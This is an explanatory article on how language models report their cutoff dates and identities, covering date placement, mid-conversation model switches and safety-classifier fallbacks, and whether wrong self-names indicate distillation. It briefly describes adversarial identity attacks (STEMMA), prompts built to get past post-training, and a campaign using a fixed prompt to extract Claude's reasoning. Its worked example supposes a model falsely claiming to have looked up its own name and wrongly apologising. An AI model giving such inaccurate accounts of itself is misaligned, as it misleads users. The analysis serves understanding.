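Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the present and a date in the question as the period being asked about. An old address could also make a question seem to be about the past. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 seem to have interpreted old addresses this way, because they gave the new province when the researchers used the ward's new name.

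The date in the prompt made a large difference for Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose default template includes the model's cutoff and today's date. With this template, the model gave only the new province in 55% of its answers to questions that named the old one. This fell to 9% when the researchers removed both dates, and when they substituted a date before the reform, 99% of its answers were the pre-reform ones. Five of six models without reasoning never used a date tool that the researchers offered them.

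Including a date in a question can also make answers less accurate. On wards whose province hadn't changed, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were 18 to 21 points less accurate when the question included a date, because they placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province.

The study covers one reform in one language. The researchers designed the experiments on date placement after seeing their first results, and most of those experiments used 80 wards and ran once. Still, the large difference between plain and dated questions matters for measuring cutoffs. A quiz that asked about Vietnam's provinces without giving a date would place many of these models' cutoffs before July 2025, even though they had learned about the reform.

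Qian and colleagues found another limit to giving a model a date. They told models to assume that today was the last day of the month before the event they were asked about. For GPT-5, this cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome already from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% and 75%). DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge more often. Telling a model to answer from the past changes what it says about its knowledge but removes nothing from its weights.

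### How Claude Fable 5's prompt handles the cutoff

Anthropic puts both the knowledge cutoff and the current date in the system prompt for its Claude apps. For Fable 5, Anthropic states that Claude's reliable knowledge ends at the end of January 2026 and tells Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jan 2026 would" if they were talking to someone from the present. The app fills in the current date and time, so the model can calculate the gap between the two dates instead of guessing either one.

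Some of the other instructions look like a response to the kind of exchange Karpathy described. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2026 that it can't check by searching. When a user asks about something that may have changed, such as who holds an office, Claude should give the latest information it has, say that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant.

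The date is in the system prompt, where Phan and Nguyen found that it had the least effect on most models. That may matter less for Claude, since Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 90% of its answers with the date there. Anthropic also tells the model how to use the date, but no published test seems to compare Fable 5's answers with and without this paragraph.

The paragraph is only as accurate as the date Anthropic writes into it. The blogger's quiz put Fable 5's effective cutoff within about a month of the stated one. If a prompt gave Opus 5 its published cutoff of May 2026 and the quiz result is right, the model would repeat the date correctly but overstate how recent its information is. Asked about an event from March 2026, it might treat its lack of information about the event as a sign that it never happened.

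Anthropic notes in the prompt that earlier messages may come from another model. This also applies to cutoffs, so Claude should not assume that a different cutoff date given earlier in the conversation is wrong.

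## What happens to earlier statements when the model changes mid-conversation

Anthropic warns Claude about earlier messages because more than one model can write the replies in a single conversation. A *model switch* is a change in which model is answering. The replies before and after it can look to the user like they come from one speaker, but the earlier ones may contain a name, cutoff date or list of abilities that belongs to a model that is no longer answering.

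### Kinds of switch

Users choose some model switches themselves. Claude's apps let users pick a different model partway through a conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the `/model` command changes the model during an active thread, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*.

Other switches result from a company's product decisions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who continued an old GPT-4o chat after that date presumably got replies from a newer model, below earlier replies that might include "I'm GPT-4o". Usage limits can also cause a switch. OpenAI used to move voice users to a smaller model, GPT-Live mini, when they reached a limit, but has stopped doing this on its Plus and Pro plans.

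*Routing* means the service chooses a model automatically, sometimes separately for each message. ChatGPT can switch this way between its Instant models, which answer quickly, and its Thinking models, which reason first. According to a copy of OpenAI's release notes on Devicebase, users can turn this switching on or off.

*Fallback* is an automatic switch to another model after a safety check blocks a request. A service could also switch models during an outage, but Anthropic's API does not do this by itself. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a safety block triggers a fallback, and if the requested model is overloaded, the developer's program gets an error. The developer can write the program to try another model when this happens. Codex has a notification for when routing changes the requested model, and the code change that added it, *Feat*, lists "capacity planning"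 as a possible future use.

### Anthropic's fallback rules

Anthropic runs automated safety checks, called classifiers, on every request to its most capable models. When a classifier blocks a request in one of the Claude apps, the app normally sends the same request to a less capable Claude model. The replacement depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give these rules:

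| Selected model | Biology and chemistry | Offensive cybersecurity | Building frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | no fallback | Opus 4.8 | no fallback |

The biology checks cover research that could help or harm, such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. By contrast, at least on the Opus models, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning and doesn't try another model.

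After a fallback, the app shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. For example, if a toxicology question to Fable 5 triggers a fallback, Opus 5 will also answer the user's later questions about planning a holiday. Even if the user switches back to Fable 5, the conversation may fall back again, because the classifier checks everything the model reads, including the earlier toxicology question.

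The classifier also checks files, search results and notes from the memory feature, so a switch can happen even when the user typed nothing sensitive. If users turn off automatic switching in the settings, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

In the API, fallback is off unless the developer turns it on, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended model for each subject or by listing up to three models. The API then runs the same request on the replacement, and the `model` field of the response contains the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, the API tends to send later turns of that conversation straight to the replacement. Anthropic calls this "best-effort", so the original model may come back at any time without any action by the user.

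If the classifier blocks a reply that is already streaming, the replacement model continues from the text written so far, so one message can come from two models. If the message began with "I'm Claude Fable 5" and the block came two sentences later, Opus would finish a reply that identified the model as Fable.

### Routing inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT, intended to send sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that routing happened "on a per-message basis", that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, so they would learn of it only by asking.

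Asking a chatbot to name its model is an unreliable way to detect a switch that lasts for one message. Suppose a user has selected GPT-4o and writes about a bereavement, and the router sends that message to GPT-5. The user notices a change of tone in the reply and asks, "Which model are you?" This question is not emotional, so the router may well leave it with GPT-4o. GPT-4o can then truthfully answer "GPT-4o", but the user wanted to know which model wrote the previous reply.

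The promise also depends on the model receiving its name as text. If OpenAI put the active model's name in the prompt for each message, ChatGPT could answer correctly most of the time. In the statement as Willison reproduces it, Turley doesn't explain how ChatGPT would know which model is active.

Some users did see a label. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that replies in GPT-4o conversations were often labeled "GPT-5 used". The user could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or mislabeled the replies. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT, so Turley's account may no longer describe how the service routes messages.

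### Whether the new model can see the switch

A label on the user's screen helps the user, but it reaches the new model only if the service also includes it in the text it sends. Anthropic describes the notice and label in its apps as things the user sees. In the API, it marks each fallback with a block in the reply that names the model that declined and the model that took over. Developers have to send this block back with the rest of the conversation on later turns. Anthropic says this is because the API uses the block's position to check the reasoning on either side of it. Anthropic does not say that the model reads the block.

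When a user changes models in OpenAI's Codex, Codex adds a notice that the new model can read. According to *Model visible context*, a Codex document on what the model receives, the notice is a message with the role "developer", which is for instructions from whoever built the program. The code in *Handle model-switch base instructions after compaction* starts the notice with a tag announcing the switch, followed by the new model's instructions. It doesn't appear to name the earlier model or mark which replies that model wrote. The new model could infer from the tag that a different model wrote the earlier replies, but not which one.

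The same code also handles *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. When the user switches to a model that can take in less text, Codex can have the previous model write the summary before the switch. The new history then consists of the user's messages and the summary. The statement "I'm GPT-5.5" remains only if the old model included it in the summary, where it might appear as a fact about the assistant, with no sign of which model said it.

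Developers can also write a notice themselves. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, they can insert a system message partway through a conversation with Fable 5.1, and the model gives it the same authority as the system prompt. A message like "Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replies above. You are Claude Fable 5.1." would answer most of the questions a switch raises. Anthropic does not give this use as an example, but nothing seems to prevent it.

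### What the new model receives

The new model receives the old replies with the role "assistant", the same role as its own. In an ordinary conversation, "I" in an assistant message refers to the model processing it, but after a switch it may refer to another model.

The new model usually doesn't receive the old model's private reasoning. Some Claude models return their reasoning in sealed blocks, which the developer's program sends back on the next turn, and only certain models can read a given block. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the matching Mythos models can read Fable 5's blocks. When a conversation falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 5, the API removes the blocks. Opus 5 then sees that an earlier reply gave January 2026 as a cutoff, but not whether that date came from a system prompt or a guess. If the user asks "Why did you say January?", Opus 5 can only make up a plausible reason.

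The system prompt often changes too. Sumedh Bala recorded the traffic between Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and its servers, and found that the tool sends different system prompts to Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (*Claude Code Costs*, 2026). In Anthropic's chat apps, the new model presumably also gets its own prompt.

The API's built-in fallback doesn't make this change. It runs the same request on the replacement model, and the developer can change only a few settings for each replacement, such as the maximum length of the reply, but not the system prompt. If the system prompt begins with "You are Claude Fable 5", Opus 5 will probably repeat that. If it does, the text of the reply will misreport the model, even though the prompt was accurate for the model the developer requested and the reply's `model` field correctly names Opus 5.

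Changing the name by hand can also cause problems. Anthropic has begun to reject Fable 5.1 requests in which a developer has edited the system prompt or an earlier message, unless the developer agrees to lose the reasoning blocks that came after the edit. It advises developers to leave the original prompt alone and add changes as new system messages. Fable 5.1 can read Fable 5's reasoning, so someone who moves a conversation from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 has a reason to leave "You are Claude Fable 5" at the top. If they forget to add the new name in a later system message, the prompt will still identify the model as Fable 5.

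### The sentence about switching

In the system prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic tells Claude that the user can switch models, so earlier messages that give another model's name or cutoff "may be accurate". Anthropic seems to have added this because Claude would otherwise read "This iteration of Claude is Claude Fable 5" in its prompt and "I'm Claude Opus 4.8" in a reply that seems to be its own, and might conclude that the reply was wrong.

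"Accurate" here must mean accurate about the model that wrote the message. According to the prompt, Claude is Fable 5, so a message identifying the model as Opus 4.8 can be accurate only if it refers to a different model.

Anthropic says "may be" because the prompt doesn't record whether a switch has happened. The app fills in only the current date and time, so a conversation that has always run on Fable 5 gets the same sentence as one that began on Haiku. Claude has to judge from the transcript. An earlier "I'm Claude Opus 4.8" is probably true and came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own app offers only Claude models, so an earlier "I'm DeepSeek" must be an error or part of a game the user set up. That sentence in the prompt doesn't help with cases in between, such as when an earlier model gave the right family but the wrong version.

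It also covers only names and cutoffs. An earlier reply might include a claim that some event never happened, or a statement like "I can't search the web" or "I don't have access to your files", which may have been true of the old model with the old settings. Claude can extend the same reasoning to these statements, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

Another passage in the prompt could have the opposite effect. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that when it makes mistakes, it "owns them and works to fix them", though without excessive apology. A model that assumes it wrote every earlier assistant message would have reason to treat a name that no longer fits as its own mistake. The sentence about switching helps it recognize that the earlier name may not have been a mistake.

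All this applies when Fable 5 is the new model, for example when a user returns to it after a fallback. In a fallback *from* Fable 5, an Opus model with its own prompt has to interpret the old replies. That prompt may well contain a similar sentence, since Anthropic reuses most of the text.

### A conversation that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5

Suppose that in September 2026 a user of the Claude app selects Fable 5 and asks which model it is and how recent its knowledge is. Fable 5 answers that it is Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, in a tier above Opus, and that its reliable knowledge ends in January 2026. When the user asks how it knows its name, it claims to have looked it up on Anthropic's servers. The user then asks whether Google has released a model called Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its prompt, Fable 5 should say that it can't tell without a web search, but suppose it says no instead.

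Next, the user asks for help designing a molecule that binds to a viral protein. The biology classifier blocks the request, and the app sends it to Opus 5, shows a notice and labels the answer. The user carries on with Opus 5. These are the statements in the transcript that Opus 5 now reads as earlier assistant messages:

| Statement by Fable 5 | True of Fable 5 | True if Opus 5 repeated it |
|---|---|---|
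| "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" | yes | yes |
| "I'm Claude Fable 5" | yes | no |
| "I'm in a tier above Opus" | yes | no |
| "My reliable knowledge ends in January 2026" | yes | no, by the published cutoff of May 2026 |
| "I looked up my name on Anthropic's servers" | no | no |
| "Google hasn't released a Gemini 3.1 Pro" | no | no, and Opus 5 may know this |

Opus 5 can safely repeat the maker and family. The model name, tier and cutoff that Fable 5 gave are still true of Fable 5, so they need correcting only if someone takes them to describe Opus 5.

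The claim to have looked up the name was never true, because a model has no way to do that. Opus 5 could recognise this from general knowledge about language models, without knowing which model made the claim. It should correct the claim if the user relies on it.

The denial about Gemini is a claim about the world, so its truth doesn't depend on which model is speaking. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, between the two models' published cutoffs. The release could not have been in Fable 5's training data but may be in Opus 5's, and this is the only statement in the conversation that the switch could help correct. Opus 5 could reasonably respond that the earlier answer was wrong and probably came from a model with an earlier cutoff.

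Opus 5 is less likely to know than the published dates suggest, because it seemed to know little from after January in the quiz on dated news events. It might tell the user that its knowledge runs to May 2026, the date in Anthropic's specifications, and then repeat Fable 5's denial.

The outcome also depends on the subject of the blocked question. If the user had asked for help with hacking tools, the app would have switched to Opus 4.8, whose published cutoff is also January 2026. The statement "My reliable knowledge ends in January 2026" would still have been true after the switch, but the model name given with it would have been false.

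A switch can make a true statement look false, too. Fable 5.1's published cutoff is June 2026. If a user asks it about Gemini 3.1 Pro, it can correctly say that Google released the model in February. If a cybersecurity question then moves the conversation to Opus 4.8, which has an earlier cutoff, the transcript will contain a claim about a model that isn't in Opus 4.8's training data. If the user asks whether the claim is right, Opus 4.8 may apologise for inventing Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who trusted the apology would reject a correct answer.

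### How the new model can go wrong

The simplest error is for the new model to repeat the old model's name. If the assistant has called itself Fable 5 earlier in the transcript, the new model is likely to give that name when asked again. A system prompt that gives the right name makes this less likely, so the risk is greatest in the API, where a developer may have written no system prompt or one that names the old model.

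A model can also give the right name but repeat the previous model's cutoff. If a user asks Opus 5, "Is your knowledge still only up to January?", it may agree because the date appears in both the question and an earlier assistant message.

Apologising for a correct statement is the opposite error. Opus 5 might write, "I'm sorry, I was mistaken earlier. I'm Claude Opus 5, not Fable 5." The name is right, but the apology is false and misleads the user about which model wrote the earlier answers. A researcher recording which model wrote each answer might change "Fable 5" to "Opus 5" for the whole conversation. A suspicious user might take the apology as an admission that Fable 5 had never been running.

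Even a model that recognises the switch can get its cause wrong. The sentence in Fable 5's prompt mentions only that users can change models, so a model that relied on it might tell a user "You switched from Opus to Fable" after the API had returned to Fable 5 automatically. Unless the service includes the reason in the text, the model can't tell whether the user chose a different model, a safety block caused the switch, or the earlier model was retired.

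In the worked example, a good answer from Opus 5 could say that it is Claude Opus 5, that Fable 5 probably wrote the earlier message, and that the cutoff given there was probably right for Fable 5. "Probably" is needed because Opus 5 has only the transcript to go on. The user can see the labels, and so can be more certain.

### What has been measured

No published study seems to have measured what models say about themselves after a switch. The nearest work is on whether a switch changes task performance. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In each test, one model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last. The study covered all 81 ordered pairs, including the nine in which a model followed itself, on 200 conversations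 from each of two benchmarks.

For each conversation, they subtracted the score that the last model got after its own earlier replies from the score it got after another model's. If *s* is the score, A the earlier model and B the last one, the effect of the switch is:

Δ(A→B) = average of [*s*(A→B) − *s*(B→B)]

Comparing the same conversation both ways makes a hard conversation count equally against each side. A positive Δ means B did better after A's replies than after its own.

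In the CoQA benchmark, the model answers ten questions in a row about a passage that stays in its input. The researchers scored the tenth answer by how many words it shared with the correct one, using F1. If the correct answer is "red car" and the model answers "old red car", two of its three words are right (a precision of 2/3) and it includes both correct words (a recall of 1), so F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 0.8. In the other benchmark, Multi-IF, the user adds a rule about length, format or wording at each of three turns, and the last reply succeeds only if it follows all of them.

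| Model that wrote the earlier replies | Model that wrote the last reply | Change on CoQA (F1) | Change on Multi-IF (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | +0.042 | +0.086 |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.013 | −0.076 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +0.010 | +0.131 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano | +0.011 | +0.106 |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 | 0.000 | −0.025 |

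The largest gains and losses on CoQA were a little over 0.04, more than half the 0.068 gap between GPT-5-nano and the larger GPT-5-mini when each worked alone. Of the 72 pairs in which the model actually changed, 16 showed a statistically significant effect on CoQA at the 95% level, and 18 did on Multi-IF. If switching had no effect, about four in each would be significant by chance.

On CoQA, switches within the GPT-5 family barely changed scores (−0.005 to +0.013). Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models from one family share conventions, so each can easily continue the other's conversation. Their Multi-IF results don't support this as a general rule. GPT-5-nano succeeded 10.6 percentage points more often after GPT-5.2's replies than after its own, and the gain after GPT-5-mini's replies was nearly as large. A weak model probably does better whenever it follows good replies from a stronger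 one, whichever company made the stronger model.

Most of the variation came from how much the earlier model tended to help or harm any model that followed it, and how much the later model tended to gain or lose regardless of which model came before it. The sum of these two effects accounted for about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. For the switch from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, the sum predicts a loss of 0.033, and the actual loss was 0.045.

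Khraishi and colleagues' explanation for the CoQA losses matters more for self-reports than the size of the losses. The passage with the right answers was in the model's input throughout, but they think the last model sometimes treated the earlier assistant answers as settled and stayed consistent with them. A model is in a similar position when its system prompt correctly identifies it as Opus 5 but the transcript contains an earlier assistant answer of "I'm Fable 5".

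The parallel is only suggestive, because neither benchmark asks a model for its name or cutoff, and a model may be more or less likely to change its stated name than its answer about a story. Khraishi and colleagues tested only switches before the last reply. They mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, with reasoning set low where possible. They recommend recording which model wrote each reply and suggest that a short instruction at the switch might help, but they did not test one.

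*STEMMA* tested self-reports by putting models under pressure in adversarial conversations. By the stricter of its two counts, the attack produced an inconsistent identity in 82% of conversations with MiniMax-M2.5, 74% with Qwen3.5-Plus and 66% with Step-3.5-Flash, but almost never with GPT-5.4-Nano or Grok-4.1-fast. That pressure came from the other participant in the conversation, whereas after a switch it comes from earlier replies in the model's own role. The models that often gave inconsistent identities might also adopt a predecessor's name after a switch, but nobody seems to have tested this.

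### What "I" refers to

Whether "I'm Fable 5" stops being true after a switch depends on what "I" refers to. When a person says "I", there is rarely any doubt who the speaker is, but the "I" in a chatbot's reply could refer to several things.

The "I" in a chatbot's reply could refer to the set of weights that produced the words. On this view, the "I" in a reply by Fable 5 always refers to Fable 5, and a later switch doesn't change what the reply meant. This suits names and cutoffs well, because a cutoff is a property of the weights, and it lets outsiders check a self-report. But the weights don't determine every name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so "I'm Fable 5" must also be about the product.

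"I" could also refer to the persona. Marks and colleagues' account of the assistant as a learned character makes this reading natural. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 both play Claude, then "I" could refer to Claude before and after a switch, and Opus 5 could truthfully say "I told you earlier that my knowledge ended in January." But the character would then have one cutoff before the switch and another after it, and some switches would leave it knowing less than it did before.

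A third possibility is that "I" refers to the model family. Anthropic's prompts suggest this reading. For example, "This iteration of Claude is Claude Fable 5" treats Claude as one thing with several versions. Under this reading, "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" stays true after any switch between Claude models. But "my cutoff" has no clear meaning, because models in the family have different cutoffs, and the reading fails altogether when a conversation moves from GPT-5.5 to Claude.

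Users are often addressing the assistant in this conversation, whichever model runs it. If a chatbot promises to use metric units from now on, the user expects it to keep doing so after the app switches models. Opus 5 would be right to keep a promise made by the previous model, and it would be unhelpful to reply that a different model had made it.

In practice, the rest of the sentence usually shows what "I" or "my" refers to. "My knowledge ends in January 2026" has to be about the weights, and "I'll use metric units" about the conversation. "I'm Claude" can be true of the persona, the family and the weights at once, so it remains true after a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

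Models could avoid much of the ambiguity by using their names instead of "my". "Claude Fable 5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2026" means the same thing whichever model reads it later, whereas the meaning of "my knowledge ends in January 2026" depends on which model wrote it. A model could give its cutoff this way when its prompt gives its full name, but if it had to guess its version, including the name would only make any error more specific.

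## Whether a wrong name shows copying or a swapped model

In 2023 Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it. When the user asked for details of its API, it linked to OpenAI's developer site. According to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), people began to suspect that Spark was ChatGPT under a new label. iFlytek denied this and said that many companies train on the same public data, including pages with OpenAI links.

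A wrong name, like the one Spark gave, is poor evidence that a developer copied another company's model. It is also poor evidence of *substitution*, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it names, usually to save money. Critics of AI companies make both accusations based on such answers, and companies may well do both of these things.

### The argument for copying

The accusation against Spark, applied to a model that claims to be Claude, has three steps:

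1. The model calls itself Claude.
2. Only a model trained on Claude's outputs would do that.
3. Therefore its developer copied Claude.

Even step 1 needs checking. The name may have come from a system prompt or from something the user wrote earlier, and a screenshot rarely shows either. The model may also give that name only rarely, or its developer may have since removed the behavior, as Moonshot seems to have done with Kimi K3's claims to be Claude.

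Claude is a counterexample to step 2. Claude Opus 4.8 has said it was DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 5 has called itself GPT-4. Step 2 would imply that Anthropic copied both models, but public text can explain these answers, as it can explain models that claim to be Siri. Step 2 would be stronger if the name were obscure, because a model that gave the name of a product nobody had written about must have got it from a less public source.

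Step 3 depends on what "copied" means. A company might put its own label on another company's service, start from another company's weights, or secretly collect millions of replies from another company's model for training. It might also train on web pages where other people had posted such replies, which few would call copying. The chatbot can give the same wrong name in all four cases.

Other evidence can be more specific. Li and colleagues also mention Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. A developer noticed that 01.AI had used the architecture of Meta's Llama without crediting Meta and had renamed two of its tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model. This evidence was in the model's files, regardless of what name the model gave. It showed that 01.AI had reused Llama's design, but it did not show that the company had reused the weights.

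### The "Spartacus" study

Li and colleagues tried to find out whether wrong names came from reuse, plagiarism or *hallucination* (a model making something up). They asked 27 models, most of them Chinese, 77 questions about identity, some in a language other than the main one in the developer's country. Another language model classified the answers. They stopped testing each model after its first identity error, so the results show which models made an error but not how often.

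Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) failed. The most common error was naming the wrong creator, which made up 63.13% of the errors recorded. Open models failed more often than proprietary ones. The number of proprietary models that failed is given as two in the text and three in a table, but only two fits the total of seven. None of the four models the researchers classed as fine-tuned failed, but all four were versions of Llama 2, so this is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

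Spark passed, answering every identity question with the same introduction, which named iFlytek. The researchers took this as proof that developers can fix the problem quickly. But a correct name doesn't rule out copying, because a developer who had copied a model could train it to give the same kind of introduction.

To look for reuse, they compared how the models wrote. They gave models questions from HC3, a public set of questions with human and ChatGPT answers, and counted how often each part of speech appeared in the replies. They then measured the distance between each failing model and the model it claimed to be. If *p* and *q* are the lists of frequencies for the two models, the distance is:

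*d* = √[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …]

In an invented example, nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 30%, 20% and 8% of one model's words and 33%, 16% and 8% of another's. The differences are 3, 4 and 0 points, so the distance is 5. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. The failing models that the researchers tested were much further from the models they named, so the researchers concluded that these were separate models that had hallucinated the wrong names. The researchers could not test Hailuo AI, one of the seven failing models, because it had no API.

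The comparison is good evidence against simple relabelling. If Spark had been ChatGPT with only the logo changed, its replies should have had ChatGPT's word frequencies. But a long system prompt can change a model's style, so even a large difference in word frequencies doesn't fully exclude relabelling.

The study provides almost no evidence about distillation. A model trained partly on ChatGPT's replies still has its own weights and much other training data, so it would write differently from ChatGPT. In the study, "hallucination" means everything other than using or replicating the named model. The researchers also assumed from the start that the developers were acting in good faith, which excluded the kind of misconduct critics suspected.

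Similar output doesn't prove copying either. Models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, sometimes looked alike, but the resemblance weakened or disappeared when the researchers used other questions from the same set.

The researchers also surveyed 244 people through Credamo, a survey platform, and kept 208 responses. Participants picked the tasks they used chatbots for, 591 choices in all, and then said which of these they would still use a chatbot for after various errors. The 591 choices fell to 510 for a chatbot that said 3.11 was greater than 3.8, and to 424 for one that gave inconsistent answers. For the six kinds of identity error, they fell to between 351 and 387, and were lowest when the chatbot gave another company's links or documentation, as Spark had done.

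These figures are rough. The number of people willing to keep using a chatbot for personal entertainment rose from 65 to as many as 85 after an identity error, which can't happen if the later answers come only from people who already used it for entertainment. A clearer result is that 29.81% of participants thought the likely cause was that the model had plagiarised another model. Slightly more blamed wrong information in the training data (35.58%) or faults in the model's design or operation (34.13%).

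### An attempt to measure distillation

Li and colleagues took different output as evidence against copying. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated similar output and wrong names as signs of copying. They combined an identity score with a similarity score. For the identity score, they pressured models with prompts meant to get past their post-training and counted contradictions about the models' identity. For the similarity score, another model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each model's replies resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

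GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted their identities most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. The researchers interpreted a high rate as a possible sign of heavier distillation, but their own comparison of base and instruct models suggests another explanation. An instruct model is a base model that has been through post-training. These are the shares of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known AI:

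| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the base models were more heavily distilled than the instruct models. But each instruct model started from its base model's weights, so any copied text that influenced the base model also influenced the instruct model. Developers also commonly train on another model's replies during post-training, which would raise the instruct scores. The scores fell instead, almost certainly because post-training taught the models their names. The score seems to measure mainly how firmly a developer trained a model to give its right name.

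The wording of the prompts mattered too. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another AI in 25% of attempts, but in only 7% by a stricter count that excluded prompts already containing identity-related words. The researchers checked 100 results for each of several groups by hand and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, which confirms that the contradictions were real but not what caused them.

On similarity to GPT-4o, an earlier release of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To validate the measure, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on their evaluation data for three rounds, and its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 to 4.22. So training on another model's replies makes a model more like it. But similarity doesn't prove that a model was trained this way, since models can also grow alike by learning from the same web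 pages or being trained to answer in the same style.

The two scores sometimes pointed to different sources. Qwen-Max was among the models most similar to GPT-4o, but when it gave a wrong identity, it often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

The most detailed public accusations of distillation don't rely on what any model calls itself. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

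Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms in the industry. It traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

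If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are far better evidence than a wrong name, because they show who asked for the replies. But Anthropic has published only a summary of them, and it competes with the companies it accused. Alongside the accusation, it also argued for stricter US export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

CNN asked the three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from any of them. OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US congressional committee earlier that month, and DeepSeek had not publicly answered those either.

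In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, including Fable 5. According to Shen, the Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded by pointing out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days. This is a fair objection to the idea that K3 was built on Fable 5, but it is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 had already been available for three days in June and a company can add another model's replies late in post-training. The objection also doesn't apply to the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models.

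In September, Anthropic made further claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In Exame's summary of these claims, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the largest campaign involved Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts between May and July. Anthropic attributed the accounts to a single effort because they all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. It attributed another 12 million exchanges, over 14 days in July, to DeepSeek.

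China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations by US agencies the day before Anthropic's report came out. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself and distils its own models, but it objects to distillation done without permission, through false accounts.

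### How much a wrong name adds

The names models give don't closely match these accusations. Alibaba is accused of by far the largest campaign, yet its Qwen models never claimed to be Claude in Ryan Greenblatt's test. He may, however, have tested models trained before the campaign began. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gives a wrong maker, it overwhelmingly names OpenAI. That is consistent with OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, but it could also come from the amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

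How much a wrong name should change someone's mind depends on how much more often it occurs in distilled models than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company distilled Claude. Suppose also that 30% of models distilled from Claude call themselves Claude, since developers often filter out the name, and that 10% of other models do so too. The odds of distillation start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A model that says "I'm Claude" multiplies them by 30/10:

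0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%

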